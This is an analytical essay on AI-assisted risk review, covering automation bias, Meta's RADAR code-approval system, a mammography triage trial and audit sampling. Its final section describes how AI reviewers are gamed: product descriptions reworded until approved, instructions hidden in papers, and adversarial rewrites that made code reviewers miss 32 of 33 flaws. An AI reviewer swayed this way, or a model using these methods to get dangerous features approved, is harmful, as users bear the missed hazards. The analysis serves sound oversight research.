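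The loss became clear in 2015, when AccComp moved to a single accounting system that lacked these functions. The expert, unhappy with the decision, soon left. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, because the program had always done it and the staff didn't know it was necessary. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's maker to correct the reports.

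The accountants relearned the work from old client files, the program's manual and the tax rules, and the firm made training compulsory. By mid-2017, their skills were clearly improving.

The evidence covers one firm and comes mainly from 25 interviews, in which people may have remembered events as tidier than they were. Nobody tested the accountants before and after. But the errors in the reports were real, and employees have little reason to invent a story about forgetting how to do their own job. The case is also stronger evidence of lost skill than the Polish colonoscopy study, where the doctors may only have been looking less carefully.

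AccComp's program followed fixed rules and was almost always right, so staff did no harm by submitting reports unread while it was running. AI reviewers overlook hazards and misjudge their severity, so a risk reviewer who submitted their reports unread would approve mistakes from the start. New staff may be the worst affected. Holmstrom and Peters expect generative AI to shift auditors from preparing work to reviewing it, which would give them less chance to learn by doing, but they have so far only proposed experiments to test this.

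A company that lost its ability to review risks would probably find it harder to recover than AccComp did. The accountants could consult the tax rules and work backwards from old reports they knew to be correct. A risk reviewer has no rulebook that lists the dangers of a new contacts tool, and no old assessments known to be complete.

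## When is an AI first pass worse than human review alone?

An AI's list of hazards improves a review if it includes hazards the human reviewer would have missed. But if reading the list causes the reviewer to miss more hazards than the AI adds, the company would have done better without the AI. *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper by Siddique from March 2026, gives a formula for when that happens. The paper contains an arithmetic mistake and some unfair comparisons, but the formula is still useful because it shows what a company would have to measure.

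### How a list can weaken a search

Siddique writes q_h for the share of a product's hazards that a person finds alone and q_AI for the share that the AI finds alone. In the paper's main example, q_h is 0.85 and q_AI is 0.65, so if a product has 100 hazards, the person would find 85 and the AI 65.

When the AI does the first pass, the person sees its list of 65 hazards before looking for others. Siddique argues that this narrows the person's thinking, and calls the effect the competence shadow. Siddique models the effect as four parts, each with a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means no harm.

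The AI's list can narrow the reviewer's search. If the list for the contacts tool is all about data leaks, the reviewer will tend to think of more data leaks and not of adults who pose as friends. Siddique assumes that the reviewer can still think of 80% of the possible hazards. Checking the list also takes time, and a reviewer who spends 70% of the effort on it has 30% left for searching. Reviewers may also doubt what they find. Someone who thinks of the man with three friends in the class might decide that he can't be much of a danger because the AI left him out. Siddique assumes that people keep 70% of such findings. Multiplying these three shares gives a = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168.

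The last part is the deadline, which managers have a reason to shorten once an AI can draft an assessment in minutes. If they cut it from 40 hours to 24, the time factor, g, is 0.6.

### The first pass in numbers

For a single reviewer, the share of hazards in the finished review is:

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × a × g × q_h

The AI's findings all count, and the person adds some of what the AI missed. With Siddique's values:

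Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

The AI misses 35 hazards. The person would have found about 30 of those working alone, but finds only three after reading the AI's list. The review therefore contains 68 hazards, 17 fewer than if the company had not used the AI.

Most of the missed hazards result from the time spent checking the AI's list. Without any of the four effects, the person and the AI would together find 95 hazards. Framing reduces this to 89, checking to 72, doubt to 70 and the deadline to 68. In this model, if a manager restored the full 40 hours, they would find only two more hazards, because the reviewer would spend most of the extra time on the AI's list.

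The comparison with unaided review depends on the schedule, however. The person working alone finds 85 hazards in 40 hours but, by Siddique's rule, would find only 51 in 24 hours. A company that was going to cut the time to 24 hours anyway would therefore do better with the AI.

That rule is also too harsh, because it assumes a person with 60% of the time finds 60% as much. People usually find the obvious hazards early. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a law from search theory in which a reviewer finds the same share of the remaining hazards in each additional hour. Under that law, someone who finds 85 hazards in 40 hours would find 68 in 24. Applying it to both the deadline and the time spent checking raises the first pass from 0.68 to 0.71, which is still well below 0.85.

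### Three other arrangements

Siddique compares the first pass with three other ways of dividing the work.

In the independent design, several people and the AI each make a list without seeing the others', and a lead analyst merges them. With k people, the formula is:

Q = 1 − ρ × q_shared − (1 − ρ) × (1 − q_h)^k × (1 − q_AI)

Here ρ is the share of hazards on which people and the AI tend to fail together, and q_shared is the share of those that everyone misses. Siddique sets ρ at 0.3 and q_shared at 0.4, so everyone misses 12% of all hazards. With three people, the result is 0.88.

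Another option is to restrict the AI to clerical work, such as formatting and filling in templates, while people do all the safety reasoning. The risk is that a task that looks clerical affects the safety content, as when an AI's draft description of the contacts tool leaves out the adult accounts. If this happens with probability ε and affects a share δ of the hazards, the formula is:

Q = q_h × (1 − ε × δ) = 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) = 0.84

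Finally, the person can search first and then ask the AI what is missing:

Q = q_h + (1 − q_h) × 0.7 × 0.7 × q_AI = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90

One 0.7 is the share of the AI's suggestions that the person accepts. The other 0.7 allows for the person's list influencing the AI, which may mostly suggest variations on it. This design scores best of the four and has some experimental support. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found fewer misses when people searched before seeing the machine's marks.

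### The break-even score is 0.84

Siddique also works out how good the AI must be for a first pass to match the person alone. Setting Q equal to q_h and solving for q_AI gives:

q_AI = q_h × (1 − a × g) ÷ (1 − a × g × q_h)

The paper gives the answer as 0.74, but its own values give about 0.84. Since a × g is 0.168 × 0.6 = 0.1008, the numerator is 0.85 × 0.8992 = 0.764 and the denominator is 1 − 0.0857 = 0.914. Dividing them gives 0.836. Putting 0.74 back into the first-pass formula confirms the mistake, because it gives 0.76 instead of 0.85.

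Because of the error, a company whose AI finds 78% of hazards would pass the printed test, even though review with an AI first pass would find only 80% of them and a person alone would find 85%.

The break-even score depends heavily on how much of their ability reviewers keep after they see the list. The table gives the break-even score for a reviewer who finds 85% of hazards alone.

| Share of unaided ability the reviewer keeps (a × g) | Break-even AI score |
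|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 |
| 10% (Siddique's example) | 0.84 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.74 |
| 75% | 0.59 |

A threshold of 0.74 would be right for a reviewer who keeps half their ability. In Siddique's example, the reviewer adds so little that the AI has to be nearly as good as the reviewer working alone.

### Unfair comparisons between the designs

The independent design reaches 0.88 with three reviewers, while the first pass reaches 0.68 with one. With three reviewers, the first pass would reach 0.73. With one reviewer, the independent design falls to 0.84, slightly below the 0.85 that the reviewer would find without AI.

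That can't be right, because adding the AI's list to the person's can't make the person's list shorter. The formula subtracts the shared blind spots on top of the 15% of hazards the person misses, so it counts some misses twice. It would give 0.78 if the AI found nothing, even though the person is assumed to find 85% alone, and only 0.88 if the AI found every hazard.

Siddique makes no such deduction from the first pass, although an AI and its reviewer can share blind spots there too. The next table treats the two designs alike, with one reviewer in each.

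| Deduction for shared blind spots | First pass | Independent lists |
|---|---|---|
| From the independent design only, as in the paper | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| From both designs | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| From neither design | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The independent design comes out well ahead in every row, so this part of Siddique's conclusion survives.

The advantage of searching first is less secure, because that order protects reviewers from the AI's influence but not from shorter deadlines. Siddique says that managers may shorten deadlines in that design too, but leaves the time factor out of the design's formula. If the person's initial search loses 40% of its time, as in the first pass, the score drops from 0.90 to 0.67.

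### How much ability do reviewers keep?

Siddique says that the four values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, but argues that the conclusions hold across a wide range. But for the first pass, with q_h at 0.85 and q_AI at 0.65, the AI's list is harmful only if the reviewer keeps less than about 67% of their unaided ability. Siddique's values imply that the reviewer keeps 10%, or 17% without the shorter deadline.

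*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) allows a rough estimate of how an AI first pass affects human review. In its experiment, 29 software developers reviewed small programs with planted problems. Some reviews started from scratch and others from a GPT-4 review, which had found 42% of the problems on average. The median review contained 50% of the planted problems in both cases.

GPT-4's review missed 58 of every 100 problems. If the developers kept everything it got right, they found only about 8 of those 58, or 14%. Without the AI they would have found perhaps half, so they kept about 28% of their ability to find these problems. This estimate mixes an average with a median, and the problems that GPT-4 missed may have been harder. But the developers had no shortened deadline, so the estimate is best compared with Siddique's 17%, which is fairly close.

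The developers who started from GPT-4's review mostly stayed on the lines of code it had commented on. Across all their reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked from scratch. They reported more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. GPT-4 is now an old model, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much.

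Estimates from breast screening are higher. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared two groups of experienced readers on the same 60 sets of mammograms. One group also saw computer marks pointing to suspicious areas. The researchers chose cases in which the computer often failed.

| What the computer did with the cancer | Found with the marks | Found without them | Share of ability kept |
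|---|---|---|---|
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% | 46% |
| Marked only the wrong area | 53% | 66% | 80% |

With no cut in time, these two shares would give first-pass scores of 0.79 and 0.89 in Siddique's example. The person alone scores 0.85, so the choice of measured value can reverse the model's conclusion about whether the first pass is worse.

The comparison is imperfect because Alberdi and colleagues did not randomly assign readers to the two groups, and because some of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. With six of those cancers excluded, readers kept 61% of their ability when the computer marked nothing and 82% when it marked the wrong area.

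The same study casts doubt on another of Siddique's assumptions, that reviewers keep every real hazard on the AI's list. Readers dismissed 19% of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly, while readers without the marks missed 10% of the same cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. But if risk reviewers also rejected 19% of an AI's valid findings, the figure for the first pass would fall from 0.68 to 0.56.

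The evidence closest to ordinary risk review is only descriptive. In *Privy* (2025), some practitioners who used a language model to write privacy impact assessments accepted its text unchanged, and participants worried that the model would bias their thinking.

An AI first pass can also help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. They checked whether each file met certain legal requirements, for example that the creditor had sued within four years of the last payment. Those who saw an AI's recommendations, with quotations from the file, were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who worked alone.

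The court had fixed the seven requirements in advance, so the AI could not leave out a question, though it could answer one wrongly. The students could also check each answer against the quoted passage. Some parts of a risk review are like this, such as checking whether the contacts tool stays off until a teenager switches it on. When the task is to find unknown hazards, nobody can give the reviewer a complete list of questions, and the framing of the AI's first pass can do more harm.

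### Do people find what the AI misses?

Siddique's formula assumes that an unaided person would find 85% of the hazards the AI misses, the same share as for all hazards. That figure is too high if the hazards the AI misses are also harder for people to find.

In one breast screening trial, the computer missed most of the cancers that people also found hard to detect. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial, in which 50 readers saw the same cases with and without the computer's marks. The computer had correctly marked 37 of the 45 cancers that people found relatively easy, but only 4 of the 15 that they found hard.

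When the hazards an AI misses are also hard for people to find, independent review helps less, but an AI first pass does no better. Suppose an unaided risk reviewer would find 85% of all hazards but only 60% of those the AI misses. The share found with an AI first pass would barely change, falling from 68% to 67%, because the reviewer was already adding so little. One person and an AI working independently would find 86% instead of 95%, which is barely better than the person alone.

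The overlap between the concerns AI reviewers find and those people find can also be very small. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested AI reviewers on instruction files for AI coding agents, and the reviewers missed 96% to 99% of the concerns people had raised. A company would have to measure the overlap on its own products.

Povyakalo and colleagues also found that the computer affected good and weak readers differently. With its help, the 44 weaker readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers. The six best readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the hard ones, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The original trial had found no significant overall effect because the gains and losses cancelled out. If risk review works similarly, a first pass might help junior reviewers with routine hazards but lead the best reviewers to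 miss some of the most important hazards they would have found alone.

### A better AI can hide the loss of human scrutiny

AI reviewers are improving, so the 0.65 in Siddique's example may soon be too low for many kinds of review, if it isn't already. With q_AI at 0.95 and everything else unchanged, the first pass reaches:

Q = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.954

This is far better than the person alone. The next table shows the result for 1,000 hazards, leaving out shared blind spots.

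| Arrangement | Hazards missed | Share of the AI's misses that the person catches |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 150 | no AI |
| AI alone | 50 | 0% |
| AI first pass, then one person | 46 | 9% |
| One person and the AI, independently | 8 | 85% |

Review quality (the share of hazards that the whole process finds) can therefore rise even when human scrutiny (the person's own search) adds little. The last column measures what that search contributes. Here quality rises from 85% to 95%, but the person catches only 9% of the hazards the AI misses. The safety of the product then depends almost entirely on what the AI misses.

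A company that measured only quality would have trouble noticing if reviewers stopped reading the assessments. The process finds 954 of 1,000 hazards when reviewers work as the model assumes, and would find 950 if they approved every assessment unread. The same thing can happen with a weaker AI. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, developers using GPT-4 produced reviews as complete as those written from scratch, but most of the content came from GPT-4.

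Even 9% may be too high for a very good AI, because Siddique assumes the person's effort stays fixed as the AI improves. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) warned against this assumption in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. People may become less attentive as a machine gets better, so a model with fixed human error rates is reliable only for small improvements in the machine.

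Lijo's model includes this change in effort. A worker checks an AI's draft for as long as checking seems worthwhile. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if it slips through. The worker should then stop checking once the chance that the draft still contains an error falls below about 0.85%. As long as the AI's own error rate is above that threshold, improving the AI reduces the time spent checking, but about 0.85% of the finished documents still contain an error.

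The threshold also depends on who is harmed by a mistake. A reviewer who counts only the hour they expect to lose from a mistake would stop checking when 10% of drafts still contained errors. In risk review, most of the harm falls on users, so a reviewer who considers only their own loss may check far too little.

Lijo also tested the effect of misplaced trust, but on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the error rate stated in its instructions was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the documents. When the instructions gave the true rate, it let none through.

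An AI's high average quality also doesn't reliably predict how well it will assess a new kind of product. Suppose the AI finds 95% of hazards in the photo-sharing app's usual features but only 80% in its first live video feature. A person reviewing the AI's list then brings the total to 82%, which is less than the person would find alone. If the person and the AI made independent lists and had no blind spots in common, they would find 97% between them. The reviewer of the live video feature sees another well-written list, with no sign that the AI is now four times as likely to miss a hazard.

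## Is it enough to automate low-risk cases and audit a sample?

Companies that automate risk reviews usually reassure people that the AI decides only low-risk cases and that people audit some of its decisions. Meta has said both about its product reviews. This can work if the AI recognises dangerous cases and the audit is good enough to show when it doesn't. But if the AI rates a dangerous case as low-risk, no person sees it unless it is audited, and an audit of a few hundred approvals will usually miss a problem that occurs once in a thousand.

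### Dangerous cases with low ratings

Suppose the company with the photo-sharing app develops 1,000 features a year, of which 50 could seriously hurt someone. Its AI reviewer sends 200 features to human reviewers, including 45 of the dangerous ones, and approves the other 800. Of those approvals, 99.4% are correct, but the remaining five dangerous features launch without the human review they would once have had. The contacts tool could be one of them if the product team described it as a way to find classmates. Human reviewers now have more time for the 200 features they see, but that doesn't help them catch the five they never see.

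Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of error. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three models 150 questions that patients might ask about breathing problems. A third of the questions described emergencies. Physicians who didn't know which model had written each answer judged whether it recommended urgent enough care.

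| Model | Not urgent enough, all 150 questions | Not urgent enough, 50 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% |

More than half of each model's errors of this kind were on the emergencies. When Xiao and colleagues resubmitted the same questions days later, 6% to 15% of the answers were clinically inconsistent with the first ones, so a case's rating may depend partly on when someone submits it. The models were answering patients, not sorting cases for a company, so these percentages don't carry over to risk review. A company should still measure errors on its dangerous cases separately.

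An audit also needs a definition of error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a review of studies, found that tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were. The study with the lowest figure may have counted only errors that could cause harm. None of the studies reported a serious injury from AI triage.

AI can also sort the parts of a single case, as the NRC's prompt does with sections of a power uprate application. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction*, tested this on software changes that had caused outages. They highlighted the two blocks of code in each change that received the most attention from a risk model. These blocks made up 26% of the changed lines on average, and in 54% of cases they covered the lines that experts blamed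 for the outage. The highlights are a good place to start, but a reviewer who read only them would often miss the cause.

### How RADAR approves code at Meta

Meta has published figures on RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes to the company's software without a human reviewer. Nagappan described it in May 2026. AI tools had greatly increased the amount of new code at Meta, and human reviewers were falling behind.

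RADAR first checks whether a change is eligible. It excludes open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law and anything that requires extra reviews. A human author must have a suitable role and belong to a team that is on call when software fails. Meta's AI coding tool uses a standard set of instructions for each kind of task. A set qualifies only if changes made with it have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely undone or rejected them. Meta also caps the daily number of changes from each set.

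Another model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, human-written changes must score among the safest 5%. AI-written changes must be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the instructions used to generate them have a good record. Departments can set their own limits, and one department effectively skips the score for changes made by bots.

Next, a language model reads the code. It accepts a change only if every part falls into a safe category, such as deleting unused code or fixing the formatting, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If there is any sign of a bug or security hole, the change goes to a person. Some edits that follow a fixed rule skip both the score and this reading, because Meta has approved the rule in advance.

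If a bot's change passes, RADAR releases it after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. Human authors can release their approved changes immediately. A colleague reviews these changes later, unless they have also passed stricter checks.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. The revert rate (how often engineers undid a change) for RADAR-reviewed changes was one third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth of the rate for other changes. Nagappan warns that the comparison is "not a causal estimate", because Meta did not choose at random which changes went through RADAR.

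The denominator of both rates is every change RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not release. If all the incidents came from released changes, and the figure for other code covers only released changes, the ratio would be about 1/31 instead of 1/50, which is still a very large difference.

### The selection effect

The changes RADAR accepts would cause incidents less often than others even if its language model approved everything, because the system only accepts changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. Nagappan gives an example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 changes would cause an incident, which is close to the outage rate of two per thousand that Liu and colleagues report. The 10,000 flagged changes include 120 of the 200, a rate of 12 per 1,000. The other 90,000 include 80, a rate of about 0.9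 per 1,000. The flagged changes therefore cause incidents about 13.5 times as often as the unflagged ones, even if no one reviews the unflagged ones.

Meta's measured results are less impressive than this example. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested several risk models on past changes. By its figures, the best model would have caught about 42% of severe incidents by flagging the riskiest 10% of changes, and about 89% by flagging the riskiest half. The safest half would have about one eighth of the riskiest half's incident rate. This split matters because RADAR accepts the safest half of changes from its most trusted AI instructions.

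The language model may account for some of the remaining gap between 1/8 and 1/50, but the eligibility rules also select safe changes. Deleting unused code is less dangerous than writing a new payment system. A set of AI instructions also loses its eligibility when it causes an incident, so RADAR stops taking changes from the sources that would have made its record worse. The two ratios also aren't strictly comparable, because RADAR's comparison group is all other changes, not just the riskiest half.

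This doesn't make RADAR a bad idea, because it is designed to automate the safest changes. But Meta can't tell from its record whether the AI reviews code as well as a person would, or how many more changes Meta could automate before incidents became more common. Meta could investigate this by also sending a random share of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers, but this would take time because incidents are rare. If other changes cause about two incidents per 1,000, one fiftieth of that rate would mean only about 21 incidents among RADAR's 535,290 changes.

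Experts examined all of RADAR's incidents, and a footnote in the paper says "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is odd, but it probably means the experts thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is more direct evidence for RADAR than the incident rate. Hindsight should have made the experts more likely to say a reviewer would have caught a bug, since bugs usually look more obvious once people know about them. But Nagappan doesn't explain how the experts reached their verdicts, and they presumably worked for Meta.

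A company can't infer its own risk from Meta's, because the same cut-off could leave far more danger in its unreviewed group. At Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, about 5% of software changes led to incidents that engineers had to document, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). If the score in Nagappan's example worked equally well there, the unflagged changes would cause about 22 incidents per 1,000, compared with 0.9 at Meta, though the two companies may define incidents differently.

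### Harm that nobody can revert

Software engineers can often limit the damage from a bad change. Meta tries new code on a small scale first and watches for faults, and engineers can restore the old version if something breaks. An outage is also hard to overlook, although its cause is harder to find if several changes went live at around the same time.

Switching off the contacts tool stops new suggestions, but the man with three friends in the class still knows those children and may have their phone numbers. His behavior also doesn't cause an outage that would alert the engineers. Nagappan points out that even for ordinary code, incident and revert rates don't capture every kind of harm.

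Physical harm can be just as permanent. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, delegates part of aircraft certification to manufacturers' own staff. The Department of Transportation's inspector general audited the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal accidents, in 2018 and 2019. The auditors found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the flight control software involved in both accidents, until after the first one. The FAA's guidance also did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. People did this work, but an AI reviewer could make a similar mistake by rating a new function as low-risk because the rest of the app was familiar.

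A low probability of harm is not enough to justify automatic approval. The company should also ask how quickly it would notice the harm and whether it could undo it. It could automatically approve a new button colour, but not a feature that introduces adults to children, even if the AI considers an incident very unlikely.

### A randomised trial of triage in breast screening

A Swedish trial called MASAI provides much better evidence that triage can work. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard procedure or screening with AI, avoiding the selection effect in RADAR's results.

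In the triage described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start but were instructed to switch on the marks only at the end of their own reading.

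Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, later reported how many cancers the screening had missed. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further screening is due.

| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
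|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher), as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's statement, also notes. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in this rate, and they could.

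In MASAI, a human radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. The trial is therefore evidence for replacing the second reader with AI in most cases, whereas RADAR and Meta's automated product reviews can remove the only human reviewer. Gommers made the same distinction in an article on ScienceBlog: "Our study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI."

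The trial also tested triage and the AI's marks together, so radiologists may have found the extra cancers mostly because they saw the AI's marks and scores. The radiologists still used their own judgment. They recalled only 39% of the women whose mammograms the AI rated most suspicious, although their instructions were to recall all of them unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists found more cancers overall with AI, including more of most types, but they found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 with AI and 40 without it), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that does not support the idea that the AI gives these cancers lower scores. Even so, a company that uses triage should check each type of hazard separately, because an AI reviewer could find more privacy problems and still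 overlook more risks to children.

The radiologists also learned from follow-up tests whether the women they had recalled had cancer, which is feedback that risk reviewers rarely get. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this may have helped the radiologists work better with the AI as the trial went on. The researchers could also use cancer registries to count missed cases in both groups. No registry records the children harmed by a product after an AI reviewer approved it, so companies rely on audits instead.

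### How many approvals to audit

In a random audit, a company picks some of the AI's approvals by lot and has people review them again from the beginning. If a share p of approvals contain a serious missed hazard and the auditor always recognises one, the chance of finding at least one in n audits is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the AI misses a serious hazard in one of every 1,000 approvals. Auditors who check 300 approvals have a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^300) of finding at least one miss. The other 74% of the time, they find nothing, and the company may conclude that the system is safe.

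| Approvals audited | Chance of finding a miss if the auditor recognises every one | Chance if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

Even if an audit of 300 projects finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 200 dangerous launches a year for a company that approves 20,000 projects. If the auditor recognises only half of the misses, the limit rises to about 2%, or 400 launches, and the audit would have to cover 600 projects to give the same assurance.

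An auditor who works from the same evidence as the AI may well do worse than half. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) examined mammograms of women with previous breast surgery or small metal clips left in the breast from a biopsy. Screening had missed cancer in 18 of the examinations. The AI had given eight of these a low risk score, nine an intermediate score and one an elevated score. Doctors eventually found eight of the cancers as lumps, nine on MRI scans and one on a chest CT scan.

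Anyone rereading those mammograms would probably have missed many of the same cancers. Auditors have the same problem if they only reread the product team's description of the contacts tool, without opening test accounts or reading users' complaints. Seeded cases, which contain a hazard the company already knows about, can help measure how many misses the auditors recognise.

A proper audit is expensive. At four hours per case, 3,000 audits take 12,000 hours and cost $1.2 million at $100 an hour. The company also can't keep adding to the same sample indefinitely, because an update to the AI may change its miss rate.

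Even a large audit prevents little harm directly. If the AI missed a serious hazard in 20 of the 20,000 products it approved, an audit of 3,000 will find three of those 20 on average. The other 17 stay on the market, and if the audit happens after launch, the three it finds may already have hurt someone. The audit helps mainly when the company uses the findings to correct other approvals and prevent new mistakes. If the auditors discover that the AI approved a tool that recommends adults to teenagers, the company should search all its approvals for similar tools and stop the AI from approving new ones.

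### Risk-weighted sampling

A company can find more misses for the same money if it audits some kinds of approval more often than others. Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 approved projects involve children, location data or contact between strangers, and that these contain 12 of the 20 misses. The company can afford 300 audits, and its auditors recognise every miss. If it chooses the 300 at random from all 20,000 projects, it has a 26% chance of finding at least one miss. If it chooses them at random from the 2,000 sensitive projects, the chance is 86%.

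The second plan will find none of the 20 misses if they all fall outside the 2,000 projects it audits. This could easily happen if the company used the AI reviewer's risk scores to choose those projects. The AI approved the dangerous projects because it gave them low scores, so choosing by score would tend to leave them out of the audit. The company should choose the sensitive group another way, such as by a fixed rule that includes every project involving children, or by user complaints.

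The company should also keep part of the audit random. With 200 audits in the sensitive group and 100 among the other 18,000 projects, it has a 73% chance of finding a miss if it has chosen the group well, and an 11% chance even if the group contains no misses.

To estimate the total number of misses from such an audit, the company has to weight each miss by the number of approvals the audited project represents. One miss among the 200 audited projects in the sensitive group suggests about ten among all 2,000 approvals in that group, while one among the 100 audited projects in the other group suggests about 180 among all 18,000. An estimate based on a single miss is very uncertain, but a miss among the supposedly ordinary projects is a good reason to audit many more of them before the AI approves any more.

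## How can an AI reviewer be gamed, misled or tuned to approve?

An audit shows how often an AI reviewer approved dangerous products. That rate can rise later, even if nobody changes the AI, because product teams learn which descriptions get approved. A supplier can also plant instructions in a document the AI reads, and a manager can raise the level of risk at which a person has to review the product.

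Apparently, no one has publicly traced a harmful launch to an AI risk reviewer being gamed, misled or tuned to approve. Companies publish little about these reviews, so this is only weak evidence that such problems are rare. Some of them have appeared in other kinds of systems already in use. Scientists have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, and Meta's advertising systems have had a lenient threshold and rules with large gaps. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments.

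### Descriptions written to pass

The team behind the contacts tool could truthfully describe it either as a way for pupils to find classmates or as a tool that suggests people a teenager may not know, including adults. If the first description gets instant approval and the second leads to a week of human review, the team will remember that when it describes its next feature.

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested how far wording alone can sway AI reviewers of scientific papers. An AI agent could rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction and discussion, but not its data, equations or results. It read the AI reviews, revised the paper and resubmitted it for up to eight rounds, keeping only the versions that did better. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

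Reframing a paper worked much better than polishing its prose, and emphasising strengths worked more reliably than answering criticisms, which often backfired. The AI reviewers sometimes treated discussing a weakness as fixing it. In a risk review, an AI reviewer might likewise give credit for a thoughtful paragraph about contact from adults even though the tool still suggests adults as contacts.

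The models in this test, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, are no longer current, and some papers may have deserved a higher score for being clearer. But the method has also worked against AI systems that review code. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers refined the descriptions attached to code changes until AI review systems in production use missed 32 of 33 real security flaws. Crude attempts sometimes backfired because they looked suspicious.

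Rewording and resubmitting a dangerous feature makes approval more likely, even if the team has no strategy. Suppose an AI reviewer wrongly approves such a feature 10% of the time, depending on chance details of the wording. If the team submits five descriptions, the chance that at least one passes is 41% (1 − 0.9^5), and with ten it is 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, but a team that reads the AI's objections before each rewrite might do even better.

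AI reviewers can also penalise submitters for being candid. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which six AI reviewers rated identical papers with different statements about the use of AI. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work, and the drop was statistically significant for three of them. A product team that loses time whenever it volunteers a risk has a similar reason to disclose less.

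People may also be more willing to mislead when a machine does the reporting. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, participants watched ten die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. The others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

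| How the participant instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Stated which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants, and a second with 801 gave very similar results. In the last row, any dial setting short of full accuracy counts as dishonest, even if it was only one notch away. Still, the dial let people profit from a lie without stating it. A product manager can do much the same by asking a chatbot to fill in the risk questionnaire "so that we can launch on Friday".

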